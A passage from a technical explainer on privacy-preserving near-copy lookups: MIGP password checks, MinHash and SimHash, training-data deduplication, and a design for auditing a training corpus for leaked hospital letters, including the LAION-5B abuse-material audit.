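If the client generates the 100 variants instead, the server needs no extra storage and the response stays small. But if the service uses a slow hash, as Google's did, the client has to compute it for every variant. Each hash took about 95 milliseconds, so a query took more than 10 seconds. When the client and server each generated 10 variants, the server needed 0.2 terabytes and a query took 1.4 seconds with the slow hash, or 0.4 seconds without it.

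The slow hash also requires a lot of computation on the server. The researchers estimated that preparing a database with 100 variants of every password would take 361.5 years of processor time.

### Deployment at Cloudflare

Cloudflare released a public demonstration of MIGP in October 2021 and also used it in a firewall product called Exposed Credential Checks. The firewall sits between a website and its visitors, so it already receives the passwords they type. MIGP lets the firewall check a password without sending the password beyond the server handling the login. The firewall then passes the result to the website, which can prompt the user to choose a new password.

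The deployment used 20-bit prefixes and eight variants from the reordered hand-made rules, all on the server. If it followed the published ranking, it would have missed both "yhTgi4567" and Cloudflare's own example, "amazon21$", because neither is among the first eight variants of the leaked password. Half of all requests took less than 135 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 573.

Over one week, the firewall flagged one similar password for every five exact matches, so it flagged 20% more login attempts than an exact check would have. Some of those attempts came from attackers or people who had mistyped their passwords, so the figure does not measure how many users had a vulnerable password.

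Cloudflare has since deprecated that product, according to its *Check for exposed credentials*, updated in August 2026. Cloudflare's *Upgrade to leaked credentials detection* directs customers to a replacement with a database of more than 15 billion passwords. The replacement still checks for similar passwords, but only for Enterprise customers, according to Cloudflare's *Leaked credentials detection*. Cloudflare does not say there whether it still uses MIGP for this. Its *Resources* page still lists the public demonstration as an active experiment.

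### Why listing variants fails for documents

Listing works for passwords because they are short and people change them in predictable ways. The number of possible changes grows quickly with length. Suppose that a text has L characters and that each can be any of the 95 printable characters on a standard American keyboard. Someone can make a single-character edit in three ways:

- delete one of the L characters;
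- replace one of them with any of the 94 others, which gives 94L possibilities;
- insert any of the 95 characters in one of L + 1 positions, which gives 95(L + 1) possibilities.

A password of L characters has 95(2L + 1) single-character edits, so an eight-character password has 1,615, a few of which give the same result. A server could store all of them, but MIGP gets useful coverage from 100 or fewer variants.

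A discharge letter of 1,200 characters has 228,095 possible single-character edits, about 26 billion pairs of those edits (228,095²/2), and about 2 quadrillion triples. At 16 bytes per entry, storing all the single-character edits of one letter would take 3.6 megabytes, and storing all the pairs would take about 416 gigabytes. Storing the pairs for all 5,000 of the hospital's letters would take around 2 petabytes.

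Even that would not cover the reposts in the earlier example. Changing a discharge date from 12/03/2025 to 15/04/2025 uses up both edits. Removing a 150-character letterhead counts as 150 deletions, even though the person who removed it made only one cut.

Some passwords have the same problem. Xiu and Wang give the example of "IloveMacOP" becoming "MacOP6789", which takes nine single-character edits although the user only dropped "Ilove" and added "6789".

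Splitting the work between the corpus holder and the hospital does not help much either. If each listed every single-character edit, their lists would share an entry only for letters that differ from text in the corpus by at most two edits. The hospital would also have to send 228,095 blinded values for every letter.

The hospital could instead list only the most likely changes, as MIGP does. Both sides could remove line breaks and convert everything to lower case before hashing, so the list wouldn't need to include those differences. The hospital could then try all 365 possible discharge dates in a year. But if a repost might also start at any of 20 places near the top of the letter and stop at any of 20 places near the bottom, the hospital would have to try 365 × 20 × 20 = 146,000 variants. None of them would match a repost with even one unexpected typing error in the remaining text.

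Pal and colleagues could also use the passwords of hundreds of millions of people to learn which changes were common, but the hospital has no comparable collection of altered medical letters.

Listing every variant is still practical for short identifiers. A nine-digit identity number has 81 possible single-digit substitutions and at most eight swaps of neighbouring digits. But many of the resulting numbers could belong to other people, so the lookup would also need something like a name to tell them apart, as MIGP uses the username. For a longer text, such as a letter, the audit needs a different kind of hash that usually stays the same when the text changes slightly.

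## Hashes that match similar documents

Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) uses functions that are likely to give similar texts the same value. Formally, an LSH scheme is a family of hash functions from which the user picks at random. The family is locality-sensitive if there are two levels of similarity, s1 > s2, and two probabilities, p1 > p2, such that:

- two texts whose similarity is at least s1 get the same value with a probability of at least p1;
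- two texts whose similarity is at most s2 get the same value with a probability of at most p2.

The random choice happens once. After that, everyone who wants to compare texts has to use the same functions.

Designers of cryptographic hash functions try to make it impractical to find two texts with the same hash or to recover a text from its hash. Turati, Kubicek and colleagues note in *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!* (2023) that locality-sensitive hash (LSH) functions usually offer neither protection, so the hash of a medical letter can reveal some of the letter's contents.

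### Measuring how similar two letters are

Software that looks for near-duplicates first breaks each text into overlapping sequences of a few words or characters, called shingles. Take this very short letter:

"Anna Bell was discharged on 12/03/2025 with pneumonia and prescribed amoxicillin daily."

Its 12 words give 10 three-word shingles, from "anna bell was" and "bell was discharged" to "prescribed amoxicillin daily". Three of them contain the date. If a repost changes the date to 15/04/2025, those three change and the other seven stay the same.

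The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of elements they share divided by the number of distinct elements in the two sets combined. The two versions share seven shingles, and each has three that the other lacks, so their similarity is 7/(7 + 3 + 3) = 7/13, or about 0.54.

One edit has such a large effect only because the letter is so short. The 1,200-character letter in the earlier example would have about 200 words and 198 shingles. Changing its date would give a similarity of 195/201, or 0.97, and cutting a 25-word letterhead would give 173/198, or 0.87.

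Scattered edits lower the similarity more. If someone replaces 10% of the words at random, a three-word shingle remains unchanged only if all three of its words do, which happens 73% of the time (0.9^3). The similarity then falls to about 0.57. With eight-word shingles, it would fall to about 0.27.

### MinHash

Comparing the letter's shingles with those of every document in a corpus would take too long. MinHash replaces each set of shingles with a short list of numbers. A hash function gives every shingle in the document a random-looking number, and the smallest is the first value in the list. Other hash functions produce the remaining values in the same way.

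The probability that two documents have the same MinHash value is equal to their Jaccard similarity, s. To see why, consider all the shingles that appear in either document:

1. The hash function puts these shingles in a random order, so each is equally likely to have the smallest number.
2. If the shingle with the smallest number is in both documents, it determines both MinHash values, and they agree.
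3. If it is in only one document, the other document's value must come from a different shingle, and they disagree.
4. The values therefore agree exactly when the smallest number belongs to a shared shingle. The probability of this is the number of shared shingles divided by the total, which is s.

For the two versions of Anna Bell's letter, the probability is 7/13. The argument requires a hash function that orders shingles at random and never gives two of them the same number. A good 64-bit hash function comes close enough.

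The proportion of MinHash values that agree is also an estimate of s. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a collection of Somali web pages, uses 64 values per document. With that many values, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.06 when s is 0.5.

### Combining MinHash values into bands

A single MinHash value is a poor test, since documents with a similarity of 0.3 still agree on it 30% of the time. Engineers therefore group the values into bands. A band is a block of several MinHash values compared as one unit, and two documents become candidates if any band agrees. Shenoy, Kuo and colleagues (2017), in *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset*, derive the probability of this for b bands of r values:

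1. The documents agree on every value in a particular band with probability s^r.
2. They disagree somewhere in that band with probability 1 - s^r.
3. They disagree somewhere in every band with probability (1 - s^r)^b.
4. They agree on at least one whole band with probability 1 - (1 - s^r)^b.

With 20 bands of 5 values, the chance of a match is 99.96% at s = 0.8, 47% at s = 0.5 and 4.7% at s = 0.3. The lookup would almost certainly find the 200-word letter after someone changed its date or cut its letterhead. If someone had replaced 10% of its words at random, the chance of finding it would be about 72%.

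Adding bands catches more near-copies, while adding values to each band reduces false candidates. Shenoy and colleagues wanted to miss as few near-copies as possible in a collection of more than 10 million clinical notes. They used eight-word shingles and tested their method on copies of notes with 10% of the words randomly changed, which had a similarity of about 0.27 to the originals. At that similarity, 20 bands of 5 values would find only 3% of the altered copies. They chose 50 bands of 2, which by the same formula would find 98%. On the full collection, however, this setting produced about 341 million candidate pairs, or more than 60 candidates per note.

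Software usually hashes each band into one 64-bit number, called a band key. Documents with the same key form a bucket, so a search for near-copies takes one exact lookup per band. Exact lookups make it possible to combine MinHash with the methods used for passwords.

### SimHash

SimHash turns a document into a single short string of bits, and it can give some words more weight than others. Each word has a hash made of bits. The word adds its weight at every position where its hash has a 1 and subtracts it where the hash has a 0. The document's bit is 1 if the total at that position is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a four-bit example with invented hashes:

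| Word | Weight | Word's hash | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bell | 3 | 1011 | +3 | -3 | +3 | +3 |
| pneumonia | 2 | 0110 | -2 | +2 | +2 | -2 |
| discharged | 1 | 1100 | +1 | +1 | -1 | -1 |
| 12/03/2025 | 1 | 0011 | -1 | -1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | | +1 | -1 | +5 | +1 |

The SimHash is 1011. If the new date has the hash 1000, the totals become +3, -1, +3 and -1, so the SimHash becomes 1010, which differs in one bit. If the surname "reed", with the hash 0101, replaces "bell" instead, the SimHash becomes 0101, which differs in three bits because the surname has more weight.

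Turati and colleagues describe a version that replaces the pluses and minuses with random numbers from a bell curve. Two documents' hashes then agree on each bit with probability 1 - θ/π, where θ is the angle between the documents' weighted word lists. If the cosine of that angle is 0.9, about 9 of 64 bits will differ on average.

A 64-bit SimHash takes up 8 bytes, compared with 128 bytes for 16 MinHash band keys, but the search has to find hashes that differ in a few bits, which an exact lookup of the whole hash cannot do. One solution is to split each hash into four 16-bit blocks and look up each block. Two hashes that differ in at most three bits must have at least one identical block. But if each bit has a one-in-seven chance of differing, as in the example with a cosine of 0.9, only about 30% of pairs share a block.

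SimHash is useful for finding very close copies with little computation, and Google has used it to detect near-duplicate web pages. MinHash handles larger edits better because engineers can tune the bands to a chosen similarity. Most training pipelines already use MinHash.

### Duplicate removal in training pipelines

Developers remove near-duplicates to save computation and reduce memorisation. *FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process, which tools from IBM, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Alibaba follow. The software makes shingles, computes MinHash values, uses bands to find candidate pairs, and compares each pair more closely. On 3 million web pages, with a similarity threshold of 0.7, IBM's tool found 92% of the near-duplicates that an exhaustive comparison found, in two hours instead of five days. The final comparison is easy for a developer that has both documents,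 but in the audit the hospital has one and the corpus holder has the other.

Settings vary even between pipelines that aim for the same threshold. Four datasets use 0.8: *SomaliWeb v1*; *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which covers Polish texts from before 1918; *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which combines web data in several languages; and *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), which contains 133 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. The last two columns show the chance that a pair becomes a candidate, calculated from the banding formula.

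| Dataset | Shingle length | Bands × values per band | Similarity 0.8 | Similarity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SomaliWeb v1* | 3 words | 16 × 4 | 99.98% | 64% |
| *Mix, MinHash, and Match* | 5 characters | 14 × 8 | 92% | 5% |
| *Wieszcz-XIX* | 5 words | 8 × 8 | 77% | 3% |
| *Nemotron-CC-Math* | 24 characters | 20 × 13 | 68% | 0.2% |

*SomaliWeb v1* reports slightly lower figures for its settings (98.4% and 63.2%), but these do not match its formula. A developer can tolerate missing a third of the pairs at the threshold because a few extra duplicates waste only a little computation, but each pair the hospital misses could be a patient it fails to warn.

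The process also works on very large collections. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes deduplicating 38.7 billion web documents. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and MinHash reduced these to 9.8 billion.

Many pipelines discard their bands after one run, but some keep them. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) describes a permanent index that the AI company Zyphra has used on more than 30 billion documents. The index records the band keys of each new dataset so that later datasets can be checked against them. With 16 bands, the keys take up 128 bytes per document, or about 3.8 terabytes for 30 billion documents. In a test with keys computed in advance, a single process indexed a billion documents in 1.75 hours.

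A developer with such an index could check the hospital's band keys without processing the training corpus again. The hospital would have to use the same shingles, hash functions, bands and text clean-up as the developer. Zyphra's index stores the keys and records which dataset each came from, but it doesn't store the documents. A match could therefore show that something similar to the letter had passed through the pipeline, but someone would have to go back to the data to find it.

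An index built during deduplication may also cover far more documents than the model trained on. Of the 9.7 billion web documents that remained after all of Olmo 3's deduplication, only 3.15 billion contributed to the main training mix. A match in an index of the larger pool would not show whether the letter was among those 3.15 billion.

The lookup would also almost certainly miss a full copy of the 200-word letter inside a 5,000-word forum thread, because the two share only 198 of 4,998 shingles, a similarity of 0.04. To find such copies, the corpus holder would have to index shorter passages or measure containment, the share of the letter's shingles that appear in the page. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, a containment check on 2,944 documents found that 180 still had at least half their content in the training set after MinHash had removed near-duplicates.

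### Why removing duplicates leaves a copy

Deduplication leaves a version of the letter in the corpus, because pipelines normally keep one document from each group of near-duplicates. *Olmo 3* kept the most recently crawled version, so it could have kept an altered repost and removed the original. An exact search for the original would then miss the repost.

The copy that deduplication keeps may even differ from the hospital's version by more than the threshold allows. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* puts documents in the same group if a chain of similar pairs connects them. If versions A and B have a similarity of 0.8, and so do B and C, the similarity between A and C can be as low as 0.6. If the pipeline keeps A and the hospital searches for C, that dataset's 14 bands of 8 give only a 21% chance of a match at 0.6, so an audit needs looser settings than deduplication does.

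More than one copy can also survive. *Olmo 3* divided its documents into 32 parts and ran MinHash on each part separately. If the division was random, two near-copies had a 1 in 32 chance of being in the same part. Some pipelines repeat documents on purpose. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese web pages, keeps one document from each group of near-copies but gives it more weight if the group was large, up to a limit. Developers who use those weights in training would show the model a widely copied letter several times.

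### When another patient's letter is a closer match

Suppose that Omar Reed left the same ward on the same day as Anna Bell:

"Omar Reed was discharged on 12/03/2025 with pneumonia and prescribed amoxicillin daily."

The other patient's letter differs from Anna Bell's only in the two shingles that contain part of the name. The two letters share 8 shingles out of 12, a similarity of 0.67. Anna Bell's letter with a changed date scored 0.54, so no threshold can accept the altered copy and reject the other patient's letter.

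The problem remains in longer letters. If two patients' 200-word letters differ only in the patient's full name, which appears three times, their similarity is about 0.89. That is higher than the 0.87 for the hospital's own letter without its letterhead. The diagnosis and treatment would usually differ too, making the other patient's letter less similar.

Highly similar clinical notes can belong to different patients. Gabriel, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and characterizing highly similar notes in big clinical note datasets*, used MinHash on 1.5 million notes from hospitals in San Diego. They inspected 100 groups of exactly two notes with a similarity of at least 0.7, and in 14 of them the notes belonged to different patients. All 17 groups with more than 1,000 notes consisted of short machine-generated texts, such as electrocardiogram reports, about many patients. Hospital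 staff often copy a patient's earlier notes, so the 14% figure does not predict the error rate in a web corpus.

The problem is more serious for some types of note than others. Cohen, Elhadad and Elhadad (2013), in *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora*, excluded notes based on templates and found that narrative notes about different patients shared only 2.9% of their text on average, compared with 29% for notes about the same patient. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, examined the records of 1,000 patients at Stanford and found that templates supplied 59% of the text in discharge instructions. A letter in a doctor's own words should therefore be much easier to match to the right patient than a standard form.

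An audit can also match the wrong letter about the right patient, because a patient's records can share text. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* reports that half the text in 104 million notes repeated earlier text about the same patient. This error matters less if the hospital mainly wants to know which patients to warn.

### Ways to tell patients apart

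Normalising the text before hashing removes differences that do not matter. Both sides can convert it to lower case, remove punctuation, write names in the same order and replace every date with the same placeholder. This makes the two versions of Anna Bell's letter identical, while Omar Reed's letter still scores 0.67, so a threshold of 0.8 would now separate his letter from hers. But the corpus holder would have to process its documents in the same way, and an existing index might have been built without these steps.

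Another remedy is to give rare words more weight. The weighted Jaccard similarity is the total weight of the shared shingles divided by the total weight of all shingles. The table shows what happens to the short letters if some shingles count five times as much as the others.

| Treatment | Anna Bell's letter with a new date | Omar Reed's letter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| More weight for shingles with names | 0.71 | 0.29 |
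| More weight for shingles with names or dates | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Placeholder for dates | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Placeholder for dates and more weight for names | 1.00 | 0.29 |

Giving names more weight ranks the letters correctly, but giving dates more weight as well reverses the order again. Rarity alone is therefore not enough to set the weights, because the details that people alter can be as rare as those that identify the patient.

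Searching by rare words can also miss more matches. In the experiment by Bore and colleagues, a method that used rare shingles to find candidates had a recall of 82% and took nine hours, while MinHash with bands had a recall of 92% and took two. The experiment does not show how well weighting by rarity would tell patients apart, because it tested web pages and the method used rarity only to find candidates, then checked them with ordinary Jaccard similarity.

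Deleting template text is the most extreme form of weighting. Cahoon and colleagues removed any sentence or paragraph of at least 50 characters that appeared in the notes of more than five patients. They also used the hospital's records of which template each note came from. Together, the two methods identified 86% of the templated text in a hand-checked sample, and reviewers judged that no more than 6.6% of the removed text was the note author's own writing. A corpus holder has neither the notes nor the template records, but the hospital could send it the blank templates, which contain no patient data. Both sides could then delete the same passages before hashing.

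Embeddings are less suited to this problem because two patients' letters about pneumonia mean almost the same thing, and the name may have little effect on the embedding. Since embeddings can capture a text's meaning, a search can still find a translated or reworded letter that shares few shingles with the original. *Nemotron-CC-Math* uses embeddings to find web pages that resemble test questions, and removes those with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The paper reports removing less than 0.002% of documents, but gives no recall figure.

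The remaining option is to hash the identifying details separately from the letter. In *Privacy-preserving record linkage using local sensitive hash and private set intersection*, Adir, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) matched people across the 2014 and 2017 copies of North Carolina's voter register. They applied MinHash to short records with details such as names, and used a cryptographic protocol to hide the records that did not match. Recall was 97.2% to 97.6%, and 96.9% to 97.8% of the reported matches were correct. With samples of a million records, 19,365 matches were wrong. The share of wrong matches would probably be larger for a training corpus, because few of its documents will match the hospital's patients, whereas many voters appeared in both registers.

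For the audit, the hospital could use MinHash to look for the normalised letter and then require a match on the patient's name and date of birth. This would rule out Omar Reed's letter but also miss a repost with the name removed. The corpus holder would need software to find names and dates of birth in ordinary text, and any it overlooked would cause further misses. Names and dates of birth are also easy to guess, so their hashes would need further protection.

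## A near-copy lookup over a training corpus

The OPRF that protects passwords can also protect MinHash band keys, because both are compared for exact matches. A near-copy lookup could therefore combine parts that already work separately. Pal and colleagues tested the bucketed lookup on more than a billion leaked credentials, and the pipelines that Bore and colleagues describe already compute band keys for training data. The procedure below is only a design, and its sizes and detection rates are calculated rather than measured.

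### The procedure

The corpus holder first builds an index:

1. It cleans the text and cuts each document into windows of 200 words, with a new window starting every 50 words. This lets the lookup find a letter inside a long forum thread.
2. It computes 100 MinHash values for each window, groups them into 20 bands of 5, and hashes each band into a band key.
3. It turns each band key into a keyed hash by raising it to a secret power, as Google did with passwords.
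4. It stores the results in 20 tables, one for each band. Within a table, the first 20 bits of an ordinary hash of the band key determine the bucket.

The hospital can then check a letter:

5. It cleans the letter in the same way and computes its 20 band keys.
6. For each band, it sends the bucket identifier and the blinded band key.
7. The corpus holder raises the blinded values to its secret power and returns them with the 20 buckets.
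8. The hospital unblinds the values, looks for each one in its bucket, and counts how many bands agree with the same window. If at least three do, the window is a candidate.
9. After a final check of the candidates, the hospital gives the auditor only the result, such as "4 of our 5,000 letters have a near-copy in the corpus".

As with passwords, the corpus holder does not learn from the lookup whether there was a match. But the bucket identifiers are derived from the letter's text, so they can still help the corpus holder check a guess at that text.

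### Storage and download size

Suppose the corpus has 10 billion windows. With 20 bands per window, the index has 200 billion entries, which take up 3.2 terabytes at 16 bytes each. Each entry could use 11 bytes for the keyed hash and 5 for the window's number. The corpus holder would encrypt the number with another part of the same keyed hash, so only someone with the matching band could read it.

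Each of the 20 tables has 10 billion entries in 2^20 buckets, or about 9,500 per bucket. The hospital needs one bucket from each table, so the download for one letter is:

20 × (10^10 / 2^20) × 16 bytes ≈ 3.05 megabytes.

That is about twice the 1.43 megabytes that Pal and colleagues gave as the limit for some settings of their password service. A 16-bit prefix would reveal four fewer bits about each band but increase the download to 49 megabytes. For 5,000 letters, the downloads would total 15 gigabytes with 20-bit prefixes and 244 gigabytes with 16-bit ones.

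These are averages, and web text is repetitive. If a licence notice fills a window in a million documents, it could add a million entries to one bucket in every table, increasing each of those buckets from about 150 kilobytes to 16 megabytes. The corpus holder could prevent this by storing no more than, say, 100 windows for any band key.

Building the index requires computing 200 billion keyed hashes. If a processor core can compute 10,000 per second, this would take 231 days on one core or less than six hours on 1,000 cores. Adding a slow hash to discourage guessing, as Google did, would take about 600 years of processor time at the 95 milliseconds per hash that Pal and colleagues measured.

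Ten billion windows that start 50 words apart cover about 500 billion words. A corpus of 5 trillion words would need an index of 32 terabytes, and checking each letter would require a 30-megabyte download with 20-bit prefixes.

### Requiring three bands to agree

The hospital can be stricter than a deduplication pipeline, which needs only one agreeing band, because the window numbers show which agreements belong to the same window. At similarity s, each band of 5 values agrees with probability p = s^5. The chance that at least three of the 20 agree is:

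1 - (1 - p)^20 - 20p(1 - p)^19 - 190p²(1 - p)^18.

The three subtracted terms are the chances that no band, exactly one band and exactly two bands agree.

| Similarity | At least 1 band | At least 2 bands | At least 3 bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 99.6% | 98.0% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 87% | 68% |
| 0.57 | 72% | 36% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 13% | 2.3% |
| 0.3 | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.002% |

Requiring three matching bands instead of one lowers detection by only two percentage points at a similarity of 0.8, but removes about 95% of the candidates at 0.5. Suppose the corpus contains 10,000 windows with a similarity of 0.5 to the letter and a million with a similarity of 0.3, most of them from other medical documents. The hospital would get about 52,000 false candidates if one matching band were enough, and about 250 if three were required.

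The stricter rule is also more likely to miss heavily edited copies. If someone has replaced 10% of the letter's words at random, which gives a similarity of 0.57, the stricter rule lowers the chance of finding the copy from 72% to 12%.

Detection also depends on the copy's position. In the worst case, a 200-word letter starts 25 words away from the nearest window, so the window contains only 175 of its words. The similarity is then 0.78, and the three-band rule detects the letter 95% of the time. If the windows started 100 words apart, the worst-case similarity would be 0.60 and the detection rate would be only 19%.

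If the repost has also lost its 25-word letterhead, the edits and poor alignment together may lower the best window's similarity to 0.69, which gives a 60% chance of detection. Requiring only two bands would raise this to 83% but would also produce more false candidates. The corpus holder could instead start a window every 25 words, which would double the size of the index.

### The closest working system

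Private set intersection (PSI) lets two parties find the items their sets have in common without revealing the rest. Adir and colleagues, whose matching of voter registers came up earlier, built a system that applies PSI to MinHash bands. It works as follows:

1. Each side computes the band keys of all its records, hashes them and raises the results to its own secret power.
2. The two sides exchange these values, and each raises the other's values to its own power.
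3. Since H(x)^(ab) = H(x)^(ba), two identical band keys give the same final value. One side compares the two lists and learns which of its records have a match.

The other side learns only how many records there were. Each side also shuffles its records first. Otherwise, someone who found matches for two neighbouring names in an alphabetical list could conclude that no name between them was on it.

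The researchers tested the system on two artificial sets of about a million (2^20) records each, with 100 people in common, and it found all 100. The two computers exchanged 11.9 gigabytes in a 43-minute run, and communication took more than half an hour of that time. Runs took between 11 and 45 minutes, depending on the network.

This system needs no buckets, so it avoids the leak from bucket identifiers, but a lookup over a large training corpus would be impractical without them. Each side has to send a value for every band of every record, and a corpus of 10 billion windows is about 9,500 times as large as either test set. Even at 16 bytes per band, the corpus holder would have to send the hospital 3.2 terabytes. The researchers also advise choosing new secret keys for every session, which would require recomputing all 200 billion values.

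The accuracy of the method depends on the records. Adir and colleagues found about 97% of the matches between the two voter registers. In *xDup*, Rausch, Chatel and Lueks (2026) tested the method for aid organisations that want to know whether someone has already registered elsewhere. They used artificial duplicates with up to four errors each and compared each record with 131,072 others. When they kept false positives below 0.1%, the method found 86.5% of the duplicates with 100 bands and 76.1% with 30. Their own method, which compares whole records instead of bands, found 99.4%.

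A few errors can change a large part of a short record but a smaller part of a letter, which has nearly 200 shingles, so the result doesn't predict how well the method would work on letters. It does show that high recall on one collection may not carry over to another.

Adir and colleagues also describe a version that reveals only the number of matching records. The side that returns the values shuffles them in groups, so the recipient can count the records with a match but cannot tell which ones match. This would suit an auditor who wants to know how many of a hospital's letters are in a corpus, but the hospital would need to know which letters matched to warn its patients.

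### Confirming a candidate

Three agreeing bands suggest that a window resembles the letter, but the number of agreeing bands only roughly indicates how similar the two texts are. Adir and colleagues estimate the similarity as (h/B)^(1/R), where h of the B bands agree and each band has R values. If 6 of the 20 bands agree, the estimate is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.87.

They suggest running PSI again on the shingles of the two texts to get the exact figure. The hospital would learn how many shingles the letter and the window share, but not which ones. If each has 198 shingles and they share 173, their similarity is 173/(198 + 198 - 173), or 0.78. The hospital can also work out that the window contains 173/198, or 87%, of the letter's shingles. The second figure is more useful because the window may include forum posts from before or after the letter.

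Even if the count is exact, the match may be another patient's letter from the same template, so the hospital could also count matches using only the shingles that contain the patient's name or date of birth.

To run these checks, the hospital must tell the corpus holder which window it is asking about, and the corpus holder can read that window. If the window is a real copy, the corpus holder learns whose letter leaked, but it would learn this anyway when the hospital asked for the letter's removal. If it is a false match, the corpus holder learns that the hospital has a similar letter. The hospital could reveal less by also asking about windows that agreed on only one or two bands. These would be better decoys than random windows, which might be about obviously unrelated subjects such as recipes or football.

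Some cases will need a human reviewer. Rausch and colleagues describe a process in which software only suggests possible duplicates. Representatives of the aid organisations then meet at fixed intervals to compare the full registrations. The researchers wanted few false positives partly because each one exposes the details of someone who had not registered twice.

The reviewer for the audit could be an independent body with a duty of confidentiality. The hospital would send that body the letter, the corpus holder would send it the window, and it would tell the hospital whether the two match. Neither side would see the other's text. An auditor could also do this work, but would then handle medical records, which the audit is supposed to avoid.

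### Checking the corpus against a registry

For the registry placement, suppose an association of hospitals runs a registry of 1 million leaked letters. With 20 bands per letter and 16 bytes per entry, the index takes up only 320 megabytes. The corpus holder can download all of it, so the lookup needs no buckets and leaks nothing through bucket identifiers.

The queries require much more data transfer and computation. The corpus holder has to blind 200 billion band keys, send them to the registry for the keyed hash, and unblind the results. At 32 bytes per value in each direction, the traffic comes to 12.8 terabytes. The process also takes about three times as much computation as building an index in the corpus placement, because each band key needs three calculations instead of one. If the corpus holder used a filter to select the 1% of windows that looked like medical text, the traffic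 would fall to 128 gigabytes, but the audit would miss any letter the filter left out.

| | Corpus placement | Registry placement |
|---|---|---|
| Database | 10 billion windows (3.2 TB) | 1 million letters (320 MB) |
| Queries | 5,000 letters | 10 billion windows |
| Data transferred | 15 GB with 20-bit prefixes | About 12.8 TB |
| What the queries expose | Bucket identifiers based on the letters | The number of windows |
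| Who learns of a match | The hospital | The corpus holder |
| Who holds the secret key | The corpus holder | The registry |

The corpus placement takes less work for a single hospital. The registry placement makes more sense if many hospitals take part, since one pass over the corpus checks all their letters. A developer can also run the registry check before training, when removing a letter from the corpus still keeps it out of the model.

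The registry placement also requires more trust in the corpus holder, because a developer that found a letter could delete it without warning the patient.

The registry would also have trouble stopping the corpus holder from guessing. A password service can limit the number of queries, but a corpus holder has a legitimate reason to send 200 billion values. Testing the 365,000 candidate letters from the earlier example would add 7.3 million values, less than 0.004% of the total. The registry sees only blinded values, so it could not tell which ones were guesses.

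A separate organisation could hold the key instead. Two systems look for duplicates across participants' datasets in federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. *Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models* (2024) finds exact copies and suggests that fuzzy hashes could extend the method to near-copies. *Deduplication-while-Training* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a key server that gives each participant keyed hashes of its texts through an OPRF. The participants send the hashes to a second server, which finds the duplicates.

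The auditor could act as the second server. The hospital and the corpus holder would get their keyed hashes from the key server and send them to the auditor, who would compare them without seeing any text. Neither side would receive the other's hashes or any bucket identifiers. But if the auditor and the key server worked together, they could test guesses about any letter or document. Wang and colleagues assume that their two servers don't collude. They also warn that hashes from different periods can be linked if the same key is kept for a long time.

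Their system is only partial evidence for this arrangement, because they tested it with exact matching on about 14,500 haiku and mention MinHash only as a possible replacement for that matching.

### The LAION-5B audit

The best-known check of training data against lists of sensitive material is *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), which searched LAION-5B for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION-5B, the dataset in which a person had found their own medical records, consists of about 5.8 billion image links with captions.

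The databases of known material belonged to child-protection organisations, so this was a form of the registry placement. Thiel, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, explained the method in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

1. The team selected the images that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe.
2. It sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and compares its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images. Unlike a cryptographic hash, a perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or compresses the image.
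3. It passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff were legally permitted to look at them and rule out false positives.
4. It used the embeddings of confirmed images to find similar ones in the dataset. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates to send to PhotoDNA.
5. It ran a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn to look for material that was not yet in any database, and sent the highest-scoring images to C3P.
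6. It compared the cryptographic hashes in LAION's metadata with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view any of the abuse material themselves. Gizmodo reported that they found 3,226 suspected instances and that outside organisations confirmed many of them.

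The audit covered only part of the dataset. PhotoDNA accepted five queries a second by default, so checking all 5.8 billion links would have taken about 37 years. About 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked. Thiel told Hendrix that the work was possible only because the dataset was open.

LAION withdrew the dataset and then searched it again using 16.2 million hashes of images and links from its partners C3P and the British Internet Watch Foundation (LAION, 2024). It compared them with hashes it had computed in 2023 and removed 2,236 links without opening any. LAION considers this number an upper limit on the known material in the dataset because many of the links were probably dead.

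The matches came from three overlapping sources. C3P's 14 million image hashes matched 1,129 entries and the Internet Watch Foundation's list matched 18, while a list of only 3,114 hashes from Thiel matched 1,714. Thiel's list probably matched more because it came from images in the dataset itself, including altered copies that PhotoDNA had recognised. If so, the difference illustrates how much an exact search can miss.

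The partners could safely give LAION ordinary hashes because nobody can reconstruct a photograph by guessing its pixels, but a registry of hospital letters could not safely do the same. Thiel's team also had no reason to hide the dataset from PhotoDNA, because it was public. The audit shows that organisations can cooperate on such a search, but it did not test the cryptography that medical records would need.

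Thiel pointed out that removing only the matches would let anyone compare the old and new versions of the dataset and get a list of links to abuse material. LAION therefore also removed about 65 million other entries that its filters had marked as suspicious. A developer that publishes its corpus would face the same problem after removing leaked letters.

### Publishing a filter of the corpus

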